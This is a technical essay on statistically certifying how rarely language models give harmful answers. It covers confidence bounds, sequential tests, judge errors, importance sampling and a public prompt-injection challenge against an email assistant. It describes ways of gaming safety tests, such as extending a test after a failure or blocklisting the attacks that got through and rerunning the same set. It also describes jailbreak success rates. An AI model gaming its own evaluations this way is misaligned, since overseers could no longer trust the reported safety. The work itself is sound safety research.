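For a test with k failures in n draws, the standard method is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Its upper end is the value of r at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have that chance. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give an interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, gives 0.04% to 0.16%, so its upper end, the one that matters for safety, is too low.

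With no failures, the interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The upper end is higher than 3/n because half of the interval's 5% error goes to the lower end. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% there, as in the rest of this section unless stated otherwise.

The formulas for the limit assume that the tester fixed n in advance, and extending a test after a failure breaks this assumption. After 2,999 harmless answers the limit is 0.1%, and if the next answer is harmful it jumps to 0.16%. A developer will then be tempted to keep drawing until the limit is back at 0.1%, which takes about 4,750 draws in total if there are no more failures, or 6,300 if there is one more. For a system with r = 0.1%, these extensions raise the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% and then 9.4%, and with unlimited extensions it would eventually pass.

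Factories avoid this problem with acceptance plans, which set the rule before inspection starts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan by two numbers: how many items to sample and how many defective ones to tolerate. The producer's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user chooses both risks and what counts as a good or bad batch, and that these choices determine how much testing is needed.

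Suppose a developer calls a safeguard good if r = 0.01% and bad if r = 0.1%. The three plans below all have a consumer's risk of 5%.

| Plan | Chance of passing if r = 0.01% | If r = 0.03% | If r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 draws, no failures allowed | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| 4,750 draws, at most one failure | 92% | 58% | 5% |
| 6,300 draws, at most two failures | 97% | 71% | 5% |

All three plans are equally strict with the bad safeguard. The first, which allows no failures, differs mainly in rejecting a good safeguard 26% of the time. A developer who has to submit a good system several times before it passes may lose respect for the test, and repeated submissions also give bad systems more chances to pass.

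Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the Second World War, lets the tester look at the results after every draw. It compares how well the two values of r explain the record so far. With k failures in n draws, the ratio is

Λ = (0.001 / 0.0001)ᵏ × (0.999 / 0.9999)^(n − k).

Each failure multiplies Λ by 10, and each clean answer multiplies it by about 0.9991. The tester rejects the safeguard when Λ reaches 20 and accepts it when Λ falls to 1/20. The chance of ever rejecting a good safeguard is at most 5%, as is the chance of ever accepting a bad one, even though the tester checks Λ after every answer.

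A safeguard with no failures passes after 3,327 draws. Each failure raises the number of draws needed to pass by about 2,560, and a second failure within the first 1,790 draws ends the test with a rejection. On average, the test takes about 4,200 draws for the good safeguard and 2,500 for the bad one, compared with 6,300 for the third plan in the table.

### Ten thousand answers to a hundred prompts

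All these calculations assume independent draws with the same chance of failure, which is reasonable for one prompt at a fixed temperature above zero. Under greedy decoding, repeating one prompt 3,000 times is little more than a single test. Most safety tests sample several answers to each of many prompts, so what they certify depends on which prompts the claim covers.

Suppose a tester picks 100 prompts at random from a distribution D, draws 100 answers to each, and finds all 10,000 clean. Each limit in the next table holds with 95% confidence.

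| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate over the 100 tested prompts | 0.03% |
| Highest r(x) among the 100 tested prompts | 3% |
| Average failure rate over D | 3% |

The first limit comes from the 3/n rule with n = 10,000. The second uses n = 100 because a single bad prompt among the hundred was sampled only 100 times.

The third uses n = 100 because the tester looked at only 100 prompts from D. If 3% of the prompts in D failed every time, a random selection of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and drawing more answers to the selected prompts would not lower that chance. With one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts, the limit for the average over D would be 0.03%. A tester who wants to certify an average should therefore use each draw on a new prompt, and save repeated draws for examining particular prompts.

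Clustering also matters when some answers fail. If s is the share of the variance that is due to the prompt and each prompt gets M answers, the answers are worth as much as a smaller independent sample, smaller by a factor of

1 + (M − 1)s.

With M = 100 and s = 0.15, which is roughly the replay rate that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found for Gemini Pro, 10,000 answers provide about as much information as 630 independent ones. A Clopper–Pearson interval that treated all 10,000 as independent would be about four times too narrow.

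*BEAVER* (2025) removes random output sampling from this kind of test. For each sampled prompt, a program computes proven bounds on the probability of a forbidden output and compares them with a threshold to classify the prompt as risky or not. This classification is deterministic, so only the choice of prompts is random, and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies directly to the share of risky prompts. In a test about private information with 300 sampled prompts, at least 42% of the prompt distribution was risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% reduced the lower bounds on the risky share by only one or two percentage points.

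### Fixing the failures and testing again

Suppose a filter misses 1% of the attacks in some distribution. A developer tests it on 3,000 random attacks, finds 30 misses, adds those exact 30 texts to a blocklist and reruns the test on the same 3,000 attacks. The filter now blocks them all, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its miss rate. But the true rate is still about 1%, so 3,000 new random attacks would produce about 30 more misses. The formula no longer applies because the developer used the results of this test to change the system.

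A better fix might have lowered the true rate, but the old attacks can't show whether it did. New attacks can, but repeated testing raises another problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of a filter, each with a true rate of 0.1%, on 3,000 new attacks per version, each version has about a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one version has a clean record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

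The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the versions. With 20 versions, each is allowed an error of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and must then withstand about 6,000 attacks without a failure, instead of 3,000, to support the same limit. Testing 20 versions therefore only doubles the number of tests each one needs, as long as the developer fixes the list of versions before looking at the results.

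*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this to filters made from a general-purpose language model. An operator improves such a filter by rewriting the instructions that tell the model what to block. The paper's first method uses one set of data to write a fixed pool of candidate instructions, then tests them on a second set with the Bonferroni correction. Among the candidates whose upper limit on missed attacks is low enough, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no candidate qualifies, the method returns nothing.

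Their second method keeps revising the instructions in light of earlier results, which would normally void the bound. To prevent that, it restricts what the search can learn from the protected data:

1. It first computes an upper limit from the training data. If this is already too high, it rejects the candidate without touching the protected data.
2. Otherwise, it computes the same limit from the protected data. If the training limit is the more cautious of the two, the search receives the training limit and learns only that the check succeeded.
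3. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded figure from the protected data, and the method deducts the cost from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

On four datasets, the selected filters stayed within the permitted rate of missed attacks in final tests on separate data. When operators permitted a higher rate, the filters let more harmless requests through.

The filters in these experiments use greedy decoding, so their outputs are not sampled, but the guarantee is still statistical. It bounds the average rate of missed attacks over the distribution that supplied the test data. It holds only if future attacks come from that same distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a text that the filter misses.

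### Mistakes by the judge

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 sounds accurate. Over 10,000 draws from a prompt that never gets a harmful answer, however, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A table that counted prompts with at least one flagged answer would list 63% of perfectly harmless prompts as failures. For a prompt with a true r(x) of 10⁻⁵, only about one flag in eleven would be correct. As failures become rarer, the judge's errors account for a larger share of the flags.

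Biroli checked two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Granite Guardian, by labelling 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in a poor form. Biroli set aside 37 unclear cases and weighted the rest to represent all 4 million answers in the run. The hand labels confirmed 79% of the HarmBench classifier's flags, 14% of Granite Guardian's, and 88% of cases where both judges flagged the answer. On the 20 requests hardest to break, only 2 of the 97 answers flagged by Granite Guardian alone were harmful, so the measured failure rate for those requests was mostly judge error.

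False flags make a safeguard look worse than it is, and a developer can correct them by having people read every flagged answer. Missed harmful answers threaten a guarantee more, because nobody has a reason to look at them. If a judge catches a share q of harmful answers, a clean record limits q × r, so the upper limit on r is 3/(qn).

Biroli also read 96 answers that both judges had passed and found that 3 were harmful, or 3%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 9%. If that rate held across the roughly 3.8 million answers the judges passed, nearly 120,000 would be harmful, about four times as many as the two judges found between them. HarmBench would then have caught only about 6% of the harmful answers. If that judge found no harmful answers in 3,000 draws, the result would support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 0.1%. The estimate rests on just three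 answers, but even at the low end of the interval, the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they found.

Having people check all the passed answers is also impractical. Reading 300 of them and finding none harmful would limit the share of harmful ones to 1%, ten times higher than the 0.1% that the automated test was supposed to establish. People would have to read 3,000 answers to establish 0.1% from human labels alone, and 3 million to establish 10⁻⁶. Measuring q on answers already known to be harmful requires less reading, but it works only if the judge recognises the rare failures in the test as well as it recognises those examples.

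### From one attempt to a campaign

A limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds allows a higher chance of success over many attempts. To keep the chance of success within B attempts to at most 1%, the tester must show that the per-attempt success rate r is at most 0.01/B, which takes about 300 × B clean tests. For 200 attempts, that is about 60,000 tests.

Tasks with several steps are more complicated, because the risk depends on the consequences of a failed step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared position just before each one. If the agent never reaches that milestone, the record is a "clean sheet".

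Take four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, and require 97.5% confidence. If the agent's chance of success is p at every milestone, all 40 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Now suppose that in real use every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Over B attempts, an unbroken run of four successes can end in B − 3 places, so

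P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × 0.00006.

After a clean test, the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

When completion is rare, covering 16 times as many attempts takes about twice as many clean results if failures erase all progress, but 16 times as many if they erase none. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can't tell how many attempts the clean results cover.

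The bound still holds if the agent changes its behaviour, provided that its chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the test does not check it. An agent that learns from its failures may break the assumption, and so may a hidden common cause. For example, suppose that an agent with a certain tool passes every milestone, an agent without it passes none, and 8.8% of campaigns have the tool. Each milestone taken alone has an 8.8% chance of success, as in the calculation, but the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns instead of 6 in 100,000.

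### Prompts that a random test will not find

Suppose that one prompt in a billion always fails, measured by its share of a distribution D, and that the others never do. A million tests on prompts drawn from D will all be clean with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%.

The tester's limit of 3 in a million is correct, because the average failure rate over D is one in a billion. But one prompt causes a failure every time, so the worst-case failure probability is 1, and an attacker needs only that prompt. Three billion clean tests would lower the limit to about one in a billion, which still wouldn't rule out such a prompt. If D doesn't include the attacker's prompt, no number of tests drawn from D will find it.

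This example works without output sampling, since every prompt in it has a fixed result. The bound is valid only because the prompts are chosen at random, so it doesn't cover someone who picks their own prompts. To cover that person, a certificate has to hold for every prompt in a set.

A public challenge in 2026 shows that a long clean record can establish little about attackers. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a secret file, and invited anyone to make it reveal the file's contents. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with brief instructions not to reveal the file. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). The zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the chance of failure per attempt.

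But the attempts were far from independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that one sender tried 20 variations in four minutes. That account dates from February, when the total stood at 4,000 emails. Counting each of the 2,000 people as a single test would raise the limit to 0.15%.

The assistant's behavior also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later senders therefore faced a more suspicious assistant than an attacker normally would, and it sometimes did not process their emails properly.

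Most of the senders tried once and did not build on earlier replies. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. The same model did much worse against the automated attacker in Anthropic's computer-use tests, but the tasks were different and the results aren't directly comparable.

Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, arguing that 6,000 failed attempts offer no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Both conclusions are reasonable. The challenge provides fairly good evidence about casual attacks by strangers, which is useful to anyone who mainly expects such attacks.

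### Certificates over sampled attacks

Several research groups now publish statistical certificates for language models, and each certificate applies to a distribution that someone specified. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for producing such certificates. The user describes situations as a network of connected items and writes rules for selecting items at random and turning them into prompts. The program draws independent prompts, checks the answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

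One of their distributions covers driving scenes in which a car turns right in the rain. Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images, gave incorrect or unsafe answers to at least 90% of them. Anyone can read the program to see which situations that figure covers, change the weather or the type of turn, and run the test again. In another distribution, the language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address.

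Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification offers "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments", because some failures are inevitable in such a large space of inputs. This claim is too strong, because the limit that Emde and colleagues proved for their topic filter holds for every prompt, although only for one output string at a time.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify whole conversations. For each of 68 dangerous goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they wrote 100 related questions and defined several distributions for drawing sequences of those questions at random. They then sampled 50 conversations per goal from each distribution, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer gave away the dangerous information. The table shows the 95% intervals for cybercrime under two of the distributions. Each end of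 an interval is the median over goals.

| Model | Questions drawn at random, some with a known attack text | Next question depends on whether the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The distribution matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's lower limit is seven times higher in the second column than in the first, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse in the first. A certificate that reported only one column would mislead readers about at least one of these models.

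The second column also shows that a statistical certificate can cover an attacker who adapts. The attacker's rule for choosing the next question is part of the distribution, so every sampled conversation is an independent run of the same attacker. The certificate doesn't cover a different rule, including a better one that somebody develops after the test.

Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate is 0–7.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal. Wang and colleagues therefore emphasise the lower limits, which for several models are high enough to be informative despite the small samples.

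Another approach calculates a limit for a whole conversation from limits for its individual turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. If p is 99%, the guaranteed probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is only 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens the calculation by dividing conversations into modes, with separate limits on the probabilities of staying safely within a mode and of moving to another. The calculation needs a worst-case limit for each turn, which a test on randomly chosen conversations cannot provide.

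## Can importance sampling measure failures too rare to observe?

Plain sampling estimates r(x) as the share of harmful answers among n draws. The typical relative error of this estimate is

√((1 − r) / (n r)) ≈ 1 / √(n r) when r is small.

If n is the number of draws and r is the rate of harmful answers, the expected number of harmful answers is n × r. An error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers, which takes a million draws at r = 10⁻⁴ and 100 million at r = 10⁻⁶. For r = 10⁻⁹, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that about 10¹¹ draws are needed. At a thousand answers a second, this would take about three years, and almost all of the answers would be harmless.

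Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from a changed distribution q, the proposal, in which harmful answers are common. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves r unchanged:

r = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y).

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n answers from the proposal and counts each harmful one as its weight, w(y) = p(y) / q(y), instead of as 1:

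estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests is exactly r, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the original model can.

Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ under the original model and 0.5 under the proposal, and that the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 draws the tester gets about 250 harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 10⁻⁴ with a typical error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need 5 million draws to be as accurate.

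The ideal proposal is q*(y) = p(y) h(y) / r. It produces only harmful answers, and each has a weight of exactly r, so a single draw would give the right result. Nobody can build it, because the formula contains the unknown r. But it shows what to aim for, and Yang and colleagues derive a formula for how much a real proposal loses by comparison:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − ρ)/ρ + χ²/ρ].

Here ρ is the probability that the proposal gives a harmful answer. The term χ² is zero if the proposal gives the harmful answers in the same proportions as the original model, and it grows as the proportions diverge. Plain sampling has the right proportions but a tiny ρ, so a good proposal has to raise ρ without changing the proportions much.

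### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of the tested model as the proposal, and they can adjust how far it departs from the original. A larger departure makes harmful answers more common but also tends to distort their relative frequencies, so the least safe version is not the best proposal.

Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the original model. With mixing, the program draws each token from a blend that gives a share α to the original model's probabilities and 1 − α to the altered version's. With switching, the altered version writes the first t tokens and the original model finishes the answer. The later tokens have the same probabilities under the proposal as under the original model, so only the first t tokens affect the weight.

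To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues look for the proposal closest to the ideal one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(y) × log[q*(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is large if q rarely produces answers that make up much of the original model's harmful output. Only the part with log q(y) depends on the settings, so it is enough to minimise

−(1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log q(yᵢ).

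The k answers in this sum are drawn from a random mix of candidate proposals and weighted accordingly. The same answers can be used to score every candidate, which avoids drawing new ones for each. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for simulating rare events. The researchers ran it on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests, then used the best-scoring settings for all of them.

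With 500 to 1,000 draws per request, importance sampling generally agreed with plain sampling, which used 10,000 draws, or 10 to 20 times as many. Estimating probabilities near 10⁻⁴ took 500 draws. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, each tested on 20 harmless questions. Its advantage over plain sampling was largest for the rarest behaviour.

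However, the 10,000 plain draws are a weak reference for rare failures. At r = 10⁻⁴, they contain one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none. At r = 10⁻⁵, they contain a harmful answer only about 10% of the time, and when they do, the reference value is at least ten times too high. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Checking that estimate to within 10% by plain sampling would take 20 trillion draws.

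The method also requires access to the model's weights. Developers can use it on their own models, and anyone can use it on open ones, but an outside tester who sees only a commercial model's answers cannot. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the estimator to models that reason at length and to multi-turn conversations, but the importance weight then becomes a product over many more tokens and is harder to keep stable.

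### A proposal that misses most of the harm

A model can fail in more than one way. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that models often refuse at first and then comply later in the same answer. Suppose a model gives such a hedged answer to some prompt with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴, and a blunt answer, which complies from the first word, with probability 10⁻⁴, so the true r is 0.001. The less safe version seldom opens with a refusal, so it gives blunt answers half the time but hedged ones with probability only 10⁻⁵.

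| Harmful answer | Probability, original model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Hedged | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 90 |

The chance that 500 draws include no hedged answer is (1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5%. Those runs contain about 250 blunt answers and report about 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the true rate. About one run in 200 includes a hedged answer, which adds 90/500 to the estimate, so that run reports 0.18, or 180 times the true rate. The average over all runs is

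0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.18 ≈ 0.001,

which is correct. The estimator is unbiased, yet no single run comes close to the right answer.

The usual checks would not reveal a problem in a typical run. The standard error is 4.5% of the estimate, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000. If the test were repeated ten times, there is a 95% chance that all ten estimates would be nearly the same. Testers often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate, but here all the observed harmful answers have the same weight. The weights of all draws, including harmless ones, should also average 1. Without the hedged answers, the expected average is 0.9991, but random variation in 500 draws is about fifty times larger than that shortfall.

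Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that the observed weights can't prove that a proposal covers harmful answers nobody has observed. The cross-entropy score has the same limitation. This proposal would score much worse if the k answers included a hedged one, but hedged answers never enter the score if no candidate produces them. False flags by the harm judge also matter more than under plain sampling. A refusal has a weight of about 2 here, so one wrongly flagged refusal would add 0.004, forty times the usual estimate.

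By the variance formula, the squared error of this proposal is about 81 times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws. A tester who took 10,000 plain draws would see about ten harmful answers, nine of them hedged, and would notice the discrepancy. But that check works only when failures are common enough to observe, and if both kinds of answer were a million times rarer, plain sampling would find neither.

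Mixing limits the weights, but only loosely. The blend gives every token at least α times its original probability, so each token can multiply the weight by at most 1/α, and the limit for an answer of T tokens is α^(−T). For 100 tokens, the limit is about 10³⁰ with α = 0.5 and about 38,000 with α = 0.9. Switching to the original model after ten tokens would lower the limit for α = 0.5 to 1,024, still well above the weight of 90 that caused the problem.

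A tester can limit the weights much more tightly by mixing whole answers instead of tokens. The original model writes the entire answer with probability α, and the altered version writes it otherwise, so no weight can exceed 1/α. But with α = 0.1 in the example, 500 draws would still miss the hedged answers 95% of the time, because only about 50 of the draws come from the original model. The rare overestimates would fall from about 0.18 to about 0.02, but most runs would still give an estimate of a tenth of the true rate.

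Under-coverage can also distort comparisons between estimators. Researchers often repeat an estimate and average the squared relative error. An estimate that is ten times too low contributes only 0.9² = 0.81, and no underestimate can contribute more than 1. With 100 repetitions of the 500-draw test, there is a 61% chance that none includes a hedged answer. The average would then be about 0.8, compared with an expected 2 for plain sampling, so the flawed proposal would look better. Yang and colleagues saw this happen for one event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Their estimates for it were the most scattered and tended to be too low, but measured by squared error, they improved the most on plain sampling.

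### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another family of methods, called splitting, divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. If there are five stages and each has a one-in-ten chance, the probability of the whole event is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) sets out an adaptive version, which needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the rare event:

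1. Draw a population of samples and score each one.
2. Set a threshold from the observed scores, for instance at the top tenth, and discard everything below it.
3. Copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size, and randomly alter the copies in a way that keeps them representative of samples above the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the level that defines the rare event, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

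If the errors at each stage are independent, five stages with 1,000 samples each give a relative error of about √(5 × 9 / 1,000) ≈ 21%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million draws to match that error at r = 10⁻⁵. But splitting relies on the score, and if a hedged answer scores as harmless until the refusal ends, the method may discard it before it becomes harmful.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished answers. The method starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them at regular checkpoints and sorts them into groups. It then copies answers in groups with few members and drops some from groups with many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

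For example, the program might have 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 98 look ordinary and 2 look as if they might turn harmful. The program then generates 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the ordinary group has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each one from the suspicious group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

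Every token comes from the original model, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups. A poor grouping wastes draws, but it doesn't suppress an unforeseen kind of harm as badly as a poor proposal can. In this example, harm that develops from ordinary-looking answers gets about half as many draws as under plain sampling. By comparison, the less safe model in the previous example produced hedged answers one-ninetieth as often as the original.

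The program can form the groups using the harm judge's score, but the first few words of an answer rarely show whether it will be harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore group early text by the model's internal representations and switch to the score later. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 draws per run. The spread for plain sampling in the table is calculated from its formula.

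| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted Ensemble, one of the best groupings | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Weighted Ensemble sampling with the good grouping needed about half as many draws as plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. With poor groupings, it did worse than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues' method also did worse than plain sampling on this prompt. The differences between the average estimates are less informative than they seem, because the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million plain draws and could easily be off by a quarter.

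Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests with 1,024 draws per run. Their method came closer to the reference values than Angell and colleagues' did in all three categories they tabulate. But harmful answers were fairly common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. In the two categories with rates above 2%, estimates from plain sampling with the same number of draws would have varied between runs about as much as theirs did, or less.

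In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues produced a real case of under-coverage. They set up each method to estimate how often a story would exceed a toxicity score of 5, then lowered the threshold, which widened the definition of harm, and reused the same samples.

| Toxicity threshold | Plain sampling | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
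| 4.5 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 12.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 28.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The less safe version was a good proposal for the stories it was meant to produce, but it produced too few of the milder ones, so the estimate at the lowest threshold was less than half the true rate. A tester could build a new proposal for the new definition, but would have difficulty knowing that one is needed, because in practice nobody has plain-sampling results for very rare failures.

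### Estimates down to one in a billion

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics. It multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends on the text's score, so that unusual texts become common. To sample from this tilted distribution, a program repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run. Samples drawn with several strengths of tilt are then combined into one estimate. The researchers applied the method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They measured how often it wrote text that was very hard to read, or text with an unusually high or low probability, but did not test harmful output.

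Yang and colleagues later tested this method on events whose probabilities they knew. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no instances of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with more computing time than their own method used. They attribute this to the program changing texts in small steps, which makes it hard to reach harmful texts very different from the current one.

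Their own method, iterative unalignment, trains the proposal. A training signal makes the event more common, and a penalty limits how far the altered model drifts from the original. The program adjusts the penalty during training according to how uneven the observed importance weights are. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it doesn't need initial examples of the behaviour, which can be hard to get when the behaviour is very rare.

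To check estimates near 10⁻⁹, the researchers needed events with known probabilities. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text. At every step the model computes the probability of that token, so a program can add up these probabilities along an ordinary sample until the token first appears. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, the sample contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears. The average over many samples approaches the event's exact probability, with a typical error under 1.5% for the rarest events. An operator whose harm judge was a list of forbidden tokens could use this method instead of importance sampling.

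Yang and colleagues aimed to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, their method needed about 1,100 draws after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including training, it used about 950 times less computation. With 128 draws after training, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value.

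The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times more efficient than plain sampling in the rarest case, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. When the probability was 0.7%, the method needed so much training that plain sampling was about 150 times more efficient. Gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

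These results show that importance sampling can measure rates as low as one in a billion when the training signal closely matches the event. For a token, the signal is its probability. Harmful advice has no such simple signal, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the signal misses some kind of event, the penalty can't recover it. They see the lack of realistic failures with known probabilities as the main obstacle to further testing.

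### Proving danger and proving safety

A tester who only wants to prove that r is at least some number can miss part of the harm without invalidating the result. Nazeri and colleagues compute such a lower limit by adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers that a search has found. If the opening of an answer already counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the search can add the probability of the whole branch. The search favours branches that are likely and whose internal representations resemble those of harmful answers. If these criteria guide it poorly, the limit is lower but still valid. The limit has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on random draws.

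The next table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B when asked a question about robbing a bank, with sampling limited to the ten most probable tokens. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. Plain sampling produced no harmful outputs, so it gave a lower limit of zero at every temperature.

| Temperature | Proved lower limit on r | Upper limit from plain sampling (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
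| 0.2 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.0% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |
| 0.8 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

The true rate could lie anywhere between the two limits, which differ by a factor of at least 10,000. The lower limit is about 70 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1.0, but the model isn't necessarily safer at 1.0, because the search may have found a more probable harmful branch at 0.4.

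In principle, such a search could also prove an upper limit on r. If the harmless answers it has found have a total probability of H, then r can be at most 1 − H. To prove that r is at most 10⁻⁶, the search would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999%. This is feasible for a model that can give only a few short replies, but not for one that writes 100 tokens of free text. Proving that a model is dangerous can take much less searching, because one likely harmful branch can be enough.

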